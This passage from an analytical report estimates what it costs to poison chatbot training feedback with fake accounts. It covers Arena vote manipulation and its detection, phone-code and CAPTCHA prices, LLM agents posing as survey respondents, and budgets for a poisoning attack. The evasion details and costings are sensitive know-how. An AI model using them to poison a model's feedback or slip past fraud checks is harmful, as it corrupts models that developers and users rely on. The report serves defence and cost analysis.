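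Min and colleagues' results weaken the rule further. They trained one classifier to recognise many models and tested it on prompts it had never seen. On answers from the real site, it identified three models correctly in 161 of 180 cases. A classifier like this does not need retraining for each prompt, which removes most of the $2.20 cost.

Someone attacking training feedback doesn't need a classifier to identify the model, because a person who rates a chatbot's answers already knows which model wrote them. If each account costs $1 and can submit 50 ratings, the 100 poisoned items from the MIT false-news experiment would require two accounts and cost $2.

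### Detecting abnormal voters

Huang and colleagues also tried to find dishonest accounts from their votes. Past votes show how likely an honest user is to prefer one model to another. The likelihood test multiplies these probabilities for all of an account's votes, x₁ to xₙ, and turns the product into a score:

$$T(x) = -2 \ln \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

Unlikely votes give an account a high score. The site simulates many honest voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them score at least as high.

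Suppose an account votes in ten battles, and 80% of honest users prefer the stronger model in each. If the account picks the weaker model five times, it passes the test, because about 3% of honest users would do so at least that often. Only 0.6% would pick the weaker model six or more times, so the test flags an account that does.

The test will sometimes flag honest users too. With a 1% threshold, it would flag up to about 4,800 of the 477,000 users in the data if all of them were honest. It also needs enough votes from each user, and the average user cast only 3.5. An attacker can abandon each account before its record looks suspicious, in which case the test has the same effect as a lower m in the cost formula.

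The test caught a simple attacker who always favoured the target and voted at random in other battles. It missed one who voted for the model placed higher in the public ranking whenever the target was absent. The target is absent from more than 98% of battles, so nearly all of this attacker's votes look normal.

Huang and colleagues' answer is to publish a slightly false ranking. The site adds random noise to the scores before releasing them and keeps the true ones. If the true ranking puts model A above model B and the public one reverses them, an attacker who copies the public ranking will prefer B more often than honest users do. The site can then compare two explanations of an account's votes:

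$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{copies the published ranking})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{honest})}$$

A large value suggests that the voter is copying. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test that wrongly flags the same share of honest users catches more copiers. In the simulations, more noise made copiers easier to detect but moved more models away from their true rank.

That is a serious drawback for a site whose product is an accurate ranking, and the defence has other weaknesses. If each user sees a different noisy ranking, an attacker with 900 accounts can average the rankings they see and reduce the noise by a factor of 30. Showing everyone the same false ranking prevents this but misleads every reader in the same way. The site would also have to withhold enough of its vote records to stop outsiders from calculating the true scores.

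Min and colleagues tried the likelihood test on their own attack. It detected the version that used the full vote record, but when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The version that used only public scores was hard to detect even without this disguise.

They also tried a simpler check, which discarded an account's next 200 votes after it had repeated the same choice too many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 repetitions, this removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent. An attacker can avoid the check by varying their votes when the target is absent.

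The last defence judged individual votes instead of accounts, so it is useful against someone with many Sybils. It discarded any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on past results. The stronger attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. The filter also discards honest votes for unexpected winners. If a developer quietly made its model worse, the site would ignore many of the votes that showed the decline.

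Huang and colleagues concede that it "would be almost unfeasible" to prevent a well-funded attacker from hiring many users to cast legitimate-looking votes, so they judge a defence by how much it raises the cost of an attack. At the time of their study, Arena's team knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, though a careful attacker's votes would look much like anyone else's.

### What Arena enforces in 2026

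Before the study, Arena already used the security company Cloudflare to block bots, limited how fast people could use the site and looked for malicious users. Huang and colleagues reported that it was adding user login and Google's reCAPTCHA.

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, updated in early 2026, allows each person one account and bans automated access. It also forbids "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes" and any payment for votes. The ban on payment covers the hired voters that the technical defences cannot stop, but to enforce it Arena would first have to find out who was paying.

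Login still seems to be optional for much of the voting. Arena's list of features that require an account includes direct chat and image comparison but not text battles. Users can sign up with a Google account or an email address, and logged-in users get higher rate limits. If visitors can vote without logging in, an attacker doesn't have to buy accounts and only has to look like many different visitors.

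Arena limits the use of each model and the overall number of chats, partly to prevent automated use, but it publishes no figures, so the limits are hard to assess from outside. In June 2026 it introduced a daily usage limit for everyone. By August it was testing a system of daily credits but exempted text and code battles, in which votes count towards the ranking. In its FAQ, Arena invites users to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. The older rate limits may still apply to battles, but Arena has not announced a cap on the number of votes per person.

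Arena's April 2026 leaderboard policy explains how the company lists models, chooses pairs and corrects for uneven sampling, but it describes no checks on voters. Arena may keep such checks secret so that attackers cannot design around them. Outsiders have no figures for m or for the share of votes Arena rejects, so they cannot work out what an attack would cost today.

Other voting sites have been more open about their defences. Hugging Face employee dylanebert suspected that bots were voting on one small leaderboard, restored earlier results and reopened voting only to authenticated users (*Temporary rollback and vote hault*). TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech systems, scores each vote for signs of abuse. It records high-risk votes but silently leaves them out of the ranking, so an attacker cannot easily tell which votes counted.

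TTS Arena also ignores votes on prompts that users typed themselves. This stops an attacker from choosing a prompt that makes the target model easy to recognise, the first step in Huang and colleagues' attack. The same rule would take away much of Chatbot Arena's appeal, since its main advantage over fixed tests is that people vote on their own questions.

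## What fake accounts cost: the Cambridge price index

The Chatbot Arena example assumed that an attacker pays $1 per account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have since published a year of real prices for getting past one of the main obstacles to opening a fake account, the code that a site texts to a new user's phone.

### Why sites text a code

An email address costs almost nothing, but getting a phone number usually means buying a SIM card. Many sites therefore text a one-time code to each new user and open the account only after the user enters it. In the 2014 paper *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues at Google found that phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much on the black market as accounts without this check.

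The code proves only that somebody could read one text message sent to that number, and SIM farms sell this access. A SIM farm's operator keeps thousands of SIM cards in equipment that receives their texts, and passes each code to the customer who paid for it. The operator can then use the same number on another site. In the Google study, numbers behind abusive accounts typically stayed in use for less than an hour, compared with a month for honest users. A company that texted the number again a few weeks later would probably catch many of these accounts, but it would also flag some honest people who had changed their number.

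Some phone numbers are free to use because certain websites publish every text they receive. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that the use of these numbers to create fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions.

Attackers can also pay people to sign up. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who obtained 2,290 YouTube accounts for about $252, or 11 cents each. Methods that look for many accounts made by one person would miss these, since different people created them. The client refused to pay for any account that YouTube had asked to verify by phone, so phone checks were still an obstacle.

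### How the index measures prices

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). The index tracks the daily price of a texted verification code for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, shops, banks and games.

The team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index could include only vendors that made their price and stock information freely available. COTSI's *Methodology* lists five selected vendors, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index built from four at a time, with others in reserve.

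COTSI weights its average prices by stock, the number of codes on offer. If one vendor offers 9,000 codes at 10 cents and another offers 1,000 at $1, the average is 19 cents, although someone who needs 25 accounts can buy them all at 10 cents. The average therefore tends to overstate the price for a small attack. It also depends on the stock that vendors report, which may differ from what they sell.

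### Prices by country

The table shows average prices for the year to July 2025 and what three attacks from earlier sections would cost at those prices: planting a narrow behaviour (25 accounts), reaching first place on Chatbot Arena (900) and supplying 10% of all feedback (11,100).

| Country of the phone number | Average price per code | 25 accounts | 900 accounts | 11,100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
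| Japan | $4.93 | $123 | $4,437 | $54,723 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $81 | $2,916 | $35,964 |
| United States | $0.26 | $6.50 | $234 | $2,886 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2.50 | $90 | $1,110 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require buyers to show photo ID. Both make a SIM farm more expensive to run.

But an attacker can usually choose the cheapest country. Facebook users can't see the phone number behind another user's account, so an account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election without most readers noticing. Chatbot users can't see each other's numbers either. Japan's higher prices would protect a chatbot company only if it required Japanese numbers or gave more weight to ratings from accounts that had them. Extra weight would give honest British users less influence because SIM cards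 are cheap where they live.

### Prices by platform

Prices also depend on the site that sends the code. Worldwide, a code cost an average of 8 cents for Meta, Grindr or Shopify, 10 cents for X or Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok or LinkedIn, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The gap between sites was wider for American numbers, which cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*.

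One explanation is that people on WhatsApp and Telegram can see each other's phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local there needs a local number. Prices before elections fit this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes for the country holding the election rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The team found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. It suspects that influence operations raised demand, although it can't identify the buyers from prices.

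Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's senior authors, told Reuters that stricter vetting might also explain the higher prices on messaging apps, and called X "quite lax". WhatsApp says it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers. A chatbot company could copy the vetting, but it has no good reason to show users' phone numbers. The Cambridge data don't separate the effect of vetting from the effect of showing numbers, so the company can't use them to work out how much stricter vetting alone would add to the price of a fake account.

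Codes for most other sites are cheap because vendors sell the same number many times. "One SIM card can be used for hundreds of different platforms," Anton Dek, who co-led the study, said in the University of Cambridge announcement. Vendors recover the cost of the card by selling codes for Facebook, Telegram and other popular apps, after which even a few cents for another code is profit. A fake account at a chatbot company that relies on phone numbers may therefore cost much less than a SIM card.

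COTSI tracks at least one maker of an AI assistant, OpenAI, which its methodology page groups with cloud providers. Neither that page nor the university's announcement gives a price for OpenAI. If an OpenAI code cost the 8 to 12 cents common elsewhere, the 900 accounts in the Arena example would cost between $72 and $108.

OpenAI sends its phone codes only by text message or WhatsApp, according to its *Can I phone verify over email/call instead of SMS?*. The WhatsApp option doesn't make the check more expensive to pass, because an attacker can choose to get the code by text. A phone check protects any chatbot's feedback only if users have to pass it before they can rate answers.

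### The price of a working account

A code does not always produce an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If each attempt costs p and succeeds with probability s, the attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, so the cost of a working account is

$$\frac{p}{s}$$

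At the American average of 26 cents, this comes to $1.24 with the first provider and at most 29 cents with the second. Facebook codes are probably cheaper than that average. At Meta's worldwide average of 8 cents, the figures are 38 cents and 9 cents. All four figures are based on the assumption that the vendor charges for failed attempts.

Much of the difference between the providers comes from the kind of number they use. Companies sell virtual numbers to businesses by the thousand, and many platforms have learned to recognise and block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is much harder to distinguish from a real customer's. At these success rates, an attacker could pay about four times as much per code for the more reliable numbers and still get cheaper accounts. Failed attempts can also get the attacker's internet address banned on some platforms.

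An attacker who controls the phone numbers can also pay less than the listed price. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, studied what happens when a site lets one number verify several accounts. Let K be the lowest price of verifying a single account, S the price of a SIM card, m the number of accounts it can verify, and c the costs that arise for every account, such as an email address. The usual estimate overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of up to

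$$E = \frac{K + c}{S/m + c}$$

Their main example uses prices from 2013 and 2014, when a code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents. They took c to be 0.57 cents and assumed that each card verified five accounts. With the most expensive card, the phone number costs 8.4 cents per account instead of 14, and E is about 1.6. With the cheapest card, E is 4.3.

Maleki and colleagues recalculated E with COTSI's recent code prices and got 3.0 to 4.3 for the United States and 1.2 to 3.1 for the United Kingdom. These figures are rough because the calculation still used the old SIM prices. This saving goes to the SIM farm, or to an attacker large enough to run one, and not to someone who buys one code at a time.

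A limit on accounts per phone number removes the saving without charging honest users more. In the 2014 example with a 42-cent card, a limit of three raises the phone cost to 14 cents per account, the same as the price of a code. Google's *Verify your account* confirms that the company has such a limit but doesn't specify it. A limit can inconvenience families who share a phone. A chatbot company could instead let them open several accounts and apply its per-user cap to the phone number, so that those accounts together contribute no more ratings than a single account. Neither rule stops a SIM farm from using the same card on hundreds of other sites.

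### CAPTCHAs, from hired people to AI

Sites often add a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) found that attackers mostly paid people to solve them. Solvers' pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to between $0.50 and $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Attackers commonly paid solving services $2 per 1,000, and sometimes only $1. The typical answer took 14 seconds, and most services were right 86% to 89% of the time.

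Software could not compete with these wages. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a solver for one type of puzzle cost $10,000 to develop. With workers available at $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles, the program would have to solve 20 million to break even, and sites could change their puzzles long before then.

AI models that recognise objects from a written description need no new training for each puzzle, which has changed this calculation. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran two free models on an ordinary laptop against Google's reCAPTCHA. The models solved 58% of one type of image puzzle and 43.5% of another, but the complete system passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions, presumably because a visitor who fails one puzzle can try another.

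Paid AI models can still cost more than people. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite an earlier solver, built on GPT-4o, that cost 2.4 cents per puzzle and was right 60.7% of the time. That is about $40 per 1,000 correct answers, twenty times the common price of human solving in 2010. *COGNITION* (2025) put the cost of an AI solution at less than 10 cents for the easier puzzle types and 10 to 100 times as much for six hard ones.

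Another solver, *CaptchaAgent* (2026), used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pass 46.8% of 225 puzzles drawn from 20 types. Google has since released much stronger models, so the hard puzzles may not stay hard for long.

Attackers can pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs instead of building their own solver. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial services that charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs and passed every puzzle-based defence. A CAPTCHA at sign-up therefore adds at most half a cent to the cost of an account. Requiring one for each of the 45,000 prompts in the Arena example would add between $4.50 and $225.

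The same services succeeded only 23% of the time against a version of reCAPTCHA that scores visitors on browser signals and behaviour instead of showing a puzzle. This version accounted for two-thirds of the bot checks that Ousat and colleagues detected on popular websites. But automated browsers that had failed the check passed it when they used a long-established Google account and its browser history. An old account can therefore be worth more to an attacker than a cheap way to solve puzzles.

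### What buyers pay for older accounts

In *registration for youtube, gmail over Tor*, a mailing-list post from his Google address, Hearn (2012) wrote that Google examined young accounts more closely and that sellers sometimes charged more for "aged accounts". He added that buying them didn't work.

More recent prices for established accounts are far higher than the price of a verification code. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reports median prices of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, based on 38,000 accounts for sale. About 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020. Many also had large followings, which buyers value too, so these prices don't show how much age alone is worth.

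A chatbot account has no followers to sell. Its resale price would depend on its age, its record and whatever influence the company gives it, and would probably be much lower. An attacker can also buy new accounts and wait, so a minimum age adds little beyond the cost of keeping the accounts active and replacing any the company closes. A company that gives older accounts more weight should expect a patient attacker to prepare farmed accounts in advance.

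### What has moved prices

The clearest example of a platform changing the price of its own accounts comes from the Google study. Sellers had found a way to get free internet phone numbers and register up to 25 Google accounts for each CAPTCHA they solved. Between October and January, this method produced 60% to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled, and the market price fell by 30% to 40%.

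In January Google blocked those numbers. It also allowed only one account per number from other known internet phone services and from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices returned to their earlier level. By April, one carrier's share of newly purchased accounts had fallen from 80% to 12%, but sellers had started using internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

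Google used a one-account limit instead of a ban for some carriers because a ban would have affected many honest people. On the most abused internet phone carrier, 41% of the phone-verified accounts were good, and on the next seven carriers in the ranking, 91% to 99% were good.

Thomas and colleagues recommend watching black-market prices for early signs that a defence is failing. A chatbot company could track the prices of accounts on its own service. A sudden fall in price would be a reason to examine the sign-up process, though prices also fall when fewer people want to buy.

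Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers. Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers. Vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. The effect is small for an attacker who doesn't need a Russian number, because Russian codes had averaged 8 cents and British ones cost 2 cents more.

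The British supply may shrink too. The University of Cambridge dates the UK's ban on SIM farms to April 2025 and describes it as the first in Europe. The ban had not taken effect when the university published its findings that December, so the index's first year of prices can't show whether it works. Even if it does, attackers can still use cheap numbers from other countries, such as Indonesia, where codes also cost 10 cents or less.

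### How long bought accounts survive

COTSI records the price of a code on the day of sale, but an account opened with that code is of little use if the platform closes it a week later. Thomas and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven sellers. All the accounts worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month.

If a chatbot company closed fake accounts at the rate Google did in 2014, an attacker would need about three working accounts for each one that lasted a month. At the American average of 26 cents per code and the success rates from the Cambridge purchases, each surviving account would cost about $0.90 to $3.90. The $1 in the Arena example is therefore a reasonable guess for an attacker who needs accounts to last. The estimate combines a 2014 detection rate with 2025 code prices, and a chatbot company may catch more or fewer fake accounts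 than Google did.

An attacker who only wants to submit ratings may not need the accounts for a month. If the company closes an account but leaves its earlier ratings in the training set, the attacker still gets what they paid for. For early detection to stop this attack, the company has to remove those ratings before it trains the next model.

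## Language models as fake users: the synthetic survey respondent

With a phone code, an attacker can open an account, but it starts out empty. If it only submits a few ratings in favour of one odd claim, the company can easily find it. To make it last, the attacker has to make it look used, with ordinary conversations, logins spread over weeks and ratings on harmless subjects. The most detailed test of whether a language model can pass for a person in this way comes from opinion polling, where researchers also cannot see who is behind an account.

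### An AI that takes surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes online surveys on its own. One part reads the survey page and enters answers with human-like pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, chooses the answers. For each survey, the program draws a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state, and the model receives this persona and all its earlier answers. The model's instructions are about 500 words long and contain no guidance on particular questions.

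Pollsters use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The program answered 20 of these questions 300 times each and made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. The personas were mostly consistent. Reported rent rose with income, and personas over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports events. But the personas knew too much, correctly naming 74.8% of US state capitals on average.

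Westwood then added an instruction to favour one party. The pro-Republican version raised the share of personas choosing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 from 38.3% to 97.3%, but the personas reported their own party affiliation much as before. Checking the mix of parties in the sample would not, on its own, have revealed the manipulation.

Each survey cost about 5 cents in model fees, while a standard survey pays a respondent $1.50. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers could have changed which candidate was ahead.

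These numbers are small because the race was close. If the leader is ahead by a fraction d in a poll of N people, an attacker needs slightly more than dN extra answers. Overcoming a one-point lead among 1,599 people takes 16 extra answers, and the same lead in a poll twice as large would take 32. The nearest equivalent at a chatbot company is an A/B test between two versions that users like almost equally. The number of poisoned ratings needed to plant a narrow behaviour in a model depends much less on the amount of honest data.

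### What the survey test left out

The 99.8% figure measures the quality of the answers. Westwood generated these answers with the model alone to save time, and ran the complete program only as a separate demonstration. A real attacker would also need accounts on a survey panel, and the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey from a link is much easier than staying on a panel for months. Panels such as Prolific keep a history for each member, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. The journal that published the original paper rejected the reply, and one of the reply's authors works for Prolific. The objection is still good, and it applies to any chatbot company that keeps similar records.

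Later tests suggest that such agents are cheap to run but take more work to hide. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through one survey 40 times each in January and February 2026 and compared them with 3,242 people.

| Agent | Cost per survey | What caught it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Three open models on a local computer | Electricity only | A hidden instruction on the page |
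| Gemini 2.5 Flash with free software | $0.04 | A hidden instruction on the page |
| GPT-4o with free software | $0.60 | A hidden instruction on the page |
| Browser Use | $0.048 | reCAPTCHA and an invisible checkbox |
| Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent | $0.50 each | A record of pasted text |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | $1.81 | reCAPTCHA |

No single check caught all nine agents, and Cloudflare's bot detection, which Arena also uses, caught none. But Rilla and colleagues did not tune the agents to avoid the checks, as a determined attacker would. The agents' free-text answers differed from human answers far more than their timing or self-ratings did, and the open models' answers differed most. This gives a chatbot company an advantage over a pollster, because its users write free text in every conversation.

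Analysing many answers together improves detection. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors identified surveys completed by agents at close to chance. Combining four behavioural cues across all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random person, so 0.5 is guesswork, and a detector at 0.75 still gets a quarter of these comparisons wrong.

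Fake respondents can also share a habit that looks harmless in any one of them. *Just Be Human* (2026) rebuilt the part of the survey program that chooses answers and found that 84 personas had answered "I don't know" at least once, while none of the human respondents had. The researchers removed that option because it would have made the personas trivial to detect.

### From survey answers to chatbot ratings

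In some ways a chatbot is an easier target than a poll. A rating takes one click, and the user chooses the subject and needs no invitation. Some of the survey checks would also work badly on a chatbot, since honest users often paste text.

The partisan experiment applies well to user feedback. A fake user could rate recipes and essays as most people would and give dishonest ratings on only one subject. Language models can often predict which answer people will prefer, so they can imitate honest raters. This would make fake accounts harder to catch with a test that looks for unlikely votes, like the one researchers tried on Chatbot Arena.

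Survey fraud can pay for itself, but chatbot companies don't normally pay for ratings, so an attacker who fakes them has to fund the whole campaign. The result is also less certain, because a fake survey answer changes a poll by a known amount, while a fake rating has an effect only through training. The attacker may have to wait for the next model to find out whether the campaign worked.

Accounts that rate too often may also stand out. Meta AI's users left a Love reaction on about 0.1% of messages, so an account that left five would need about 5,000 messages to match the average. Some honest users react much more often, so an attacker could exceed the average somewhat without standing out. Even so, an attacker running a convincing account would spend most of the effort on conversation unrelated to the attack.

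### Costs that fall and costs that remain

Language models can produce this conversation with little effort. They can write varied prompts in the voice of a persona, return to the account for months and rate ordinary answers plausibly. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that some commercial agents refused to complete surveys on ethical grounds and that usage quotas limited how many surveys they could complete. But an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer has no quota, and no provider can shut the model down.

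A language model can't create a phone number, though. Somebody still has to rent one to receive the verification code, and requiring a payment method or an in-person biometric check adds another obstacle that better text doesn't remove. These checks apply to the person who opens the account. Westwood points out that an identity check at the start of a survey doesn't guarantee that a human completes it. Similarly, a verified person could let an agent use their chatbot account.

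### Why the next account costs less than the first

The remaining costs don't rise evenly with the number of accounts, because accounts can share a phone number or an internet address. Maleki and colleagues call the resulting saving identity amortization. In their example, a 42-cent SIM card can verify five accounts, and each account needs another 0.57 cents for things such as an email address. The first account therefore costs 42.57 cents, the next four cost 0.57 cents each, and the sixth needs a new card.

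The software that runs the accounts is a more extreme case, though Maleki and colleagues don't discuss it. Once an attacker has a program that creates personas and operates a browser, the same program can run forty accounts or four thousand, and the attacker then pays only for each session.

Sharing also means a higher price can fall on honest users instead of attackers. In the researchers' example, an honest user buys one verification code, while an attacker who wants 60 accounts buys 12 SIM cards. The table shows who pays for each change when a SIM card costs 42 cents.

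| Change | Extra cost to the attacker | Extra cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Verification code costs 1 cent more | $0 | 1 cent |
| SIM card costs 1 cent more | 12 cents | $0 |
| Every account costs 1 cent more | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| Limit of three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 |

The limit raises the attacker's total from $5.38 to $8.74. An honest person who needs several accounts on one number may also have to pay more, a cost the table doesn't include.

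In 2023, Tor, an anonymity network that relies on volunteers' servers, raised its limit on servers per internet address from two to eight in two steps. Maleki and colleagues calculated that this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to control a quarter of the servers that act as directories for Tor's hidden services, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a server. They did not find that anyone had exploited the change.

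### AI-run accounts on social media

By 2026 AI agents were running networks of fake accounts. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) draws on interviews with US officials and security researchers to describe campaigns by Iran, China and two Israeli companies. Hundreds of agents opened accounts and posted on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The operators used open Chinese models and had turned off the safeguards in most cases. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers.

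One of the Israeli cases shows that obtaining accounts can be harder than running them. *NYT*, a Jerusalem Post article on the New York Times investigation of these campaigns, reports that the company IntelEye said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 worked. At that rate, a working account costs ten times the purchase price. IntelEye described the project as defensive research and said the agents' comments had little success. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that Meta detected and removed most of the accounts linked to the operation.

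Other operators seem to have kept using older methods. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found no major increase in fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. Each group had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts. Their operators posted half as often and reused old accounts, and more of the pro-Russian accounts went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. The company's method excludes accounts made for a single campaign and those that never mention China, Russia or Ukraine, so it could miss some AI-run networks. Its findings still suggest that operators value accounts with a history.

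None of these cases is a documented attack on the feedback that trains a deployed model. The networks tried to influence people on social media, and the MIT team poisoned models in an experiment. Outsiders would have trouble detecting an attack on feedback, because the company holds the ratings and may not publish what it finds.

### An illustrative attack budget

Suppose an attacker needs 200 poisoned items in the training set, the number used in the main MIT experiments, and the company accepts five items per account. If the company trains on all its feedback, the attacker needs 40 accounts, which cost about $4 to $10 at 10 to 26 cents per phone code.

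The company can make this much more expensive by training on a random sample. If it uses a fraction s of all feedback and accepts m items per account, an attacker who wants k items in the training set needs on average

$$\frac{k}{s\,m}$$

accounts. With a 1% sample, this comes to 20,000 submitted items from 4,000 accounts, and the phone codes cost $400 to $1,040. An attacker who submitted only the original 200 items would expect two of them to enter the training set.

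Random sampling depends on the per-user cap, since without one a single account could submit all 20,000 items. It also works only against attacks that need a fixed number of items. An attacker who supplies 10% of all feedback will still supply about 10% of a random sample. Sampling also discards 99% of the honest feedback, which probably leaves a popular chatbot with enough on common subjects but not in rare languages or specialist fields.

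Westwood notes that pollsters can use a stronger sampling method, choosing people from a list of home addresses instead of letting anyone join, which is probably immune to the attack. A chatbot company could borrow part of this idea by asking randomly chosen users to rate answers to prompts that the company selects. An attacker could still have accounts in the sample but could no longer choose the unusual prompts that the MIT attack needs.

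Now suppose the company also ignores accounts that are less than 60 days old or have not been active. If each account has one session a day for 60 days, 40 accounts need 2,400 sessions and 4,000 accounts need 240,000. The estimate below uses the survey costs that Rilla and colleagues measured in early 2026 as a rough price for a chatbot session.

| Expense | 40 accounts, all feedback used | 4,000 accounts, random 1% used |
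|---|---|---|
| Phone codes | $4–$10 | $400–$1,040 |
| 60 days of upkeep at 4 cents per session | $96 | $9,600 |
| 60 days of upkeep at 60 cents per session | $1,440 | $144,000 |

Even at the lower price, upkeep costs far more than the phone codes. The attacker can reduce the upkeep cost by visiting each account once a week, which takes nine sessions per account and cuts the lower figures to about $14 and $1,440. If the company checks an account's age but not its activity, upkeep costs almost nothing.

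A local model could also cut costs. The fastest local model in the survey test took about five minutes per survey, which would use roughly a cent of electricity on an 800-watt computer at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. One such computer could visit 40 accounts in about three and a half hours a day, but 4,000 daily visits would take about 15 computers running 24 hours a day.

The table assumes that every account survives. If the company closed accounts at the rate Google did in 2014, and kept doing so for a second month, only about one in ten would last 60 days. The attacker would have to start with about 390 accounts to keep 40, and total upkeep would be nearly four times as high. Google's figure comes from accounts bought in bulk, so accounts with convincing activity might survive more often.

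An individual could afford the smaller attack, and a company or a government could afford the larger one. In August 2026, X said it had found a Chinese network of 200,000 bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. That is 50 times as many as the larger attack needs, although it isn't clear whether AI ran them. An attacker in a hurry may care more about the 60-day wait than the money.

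### Shared traces and AI screening

Reusing a resource such as a phone number makes extra accounts cheaper, but it can also link them. If an attacker verifies 40 accounts with eight phone numbers, the company can sort them into eight groups of five and examine each group together. Maleki and colleagues warn that a shared resource doesn't prove common control, since a family may share a phone. An attacker can avoid the link by paying for separate numbers, but then loses the saving.

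The model can also leave traces. Thousands of accounts that use the same model and similar instructions may share habits of wording, like the "I don't know" answers in the survey test. A company that provides the model may see the fake personas being written. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that asked for social media posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI banned the accounts, but it would not have seen those requests if the group had run an open model on its own computers.

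Developers can also use language models to screen feedback, and a simulation offers some evidence that this helps. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with AI models as buyers and sellers, in which one dishonest operator ran several sellers under different names. The operator varied the style of the listings and replaced any seller whose reputation fell below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8.

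Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations while fake sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but ordinary AI buyers didn't use this difference consistently. The researchers then told the buyers to compare each listing's price with its claimed quality, check the seller's reputation and look for patterns across listings. When six of the twelve sellers were fake, these instructions cut the fake sellers' share of revenue by about 30%. Screening by a model can therefore reduce the damage, though the fake sellers kept most of their revenue.

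A chatbot company could give a screening model each account's ratings and conversations and ask it to look for similar patterns. Screening all feedback this way would be expensive, but a company that trains on a random 1% of it has to screen only the accounts in that sample.

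## Limits on how much one user can contribute to training

Sampling or screening feedback helps little if one account can fill the training set. A cap on each user's contributions prevents this and, unlike a rate limit on voting, does not reset. Developers have used such caps for years, mainly to get better data.

### Caps in two published pipelines

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions. OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and used at most 200 from each user ID. According to an appendix, the aim was to include a variety of uses, and the limit was roughly 200 per organisation. The difference would matter in an attack, because an organisation with 20 user IDs could contribute 4,000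 prompts under the per-ID limit but only about 200 under the per-organisation limit.

Few customers came near the 200-prompt limit. On average they contributed 5.35 prompts each to the reward model's training data, and a customer who reached the limit would have supplied less than 1% of all customer prompts. Hired contractors, rather than customers, ranked the answers. If OpenAI had applied the same limit to user ratings, one account could have supplied all 200 poisoned items used in the main MIT experiments.

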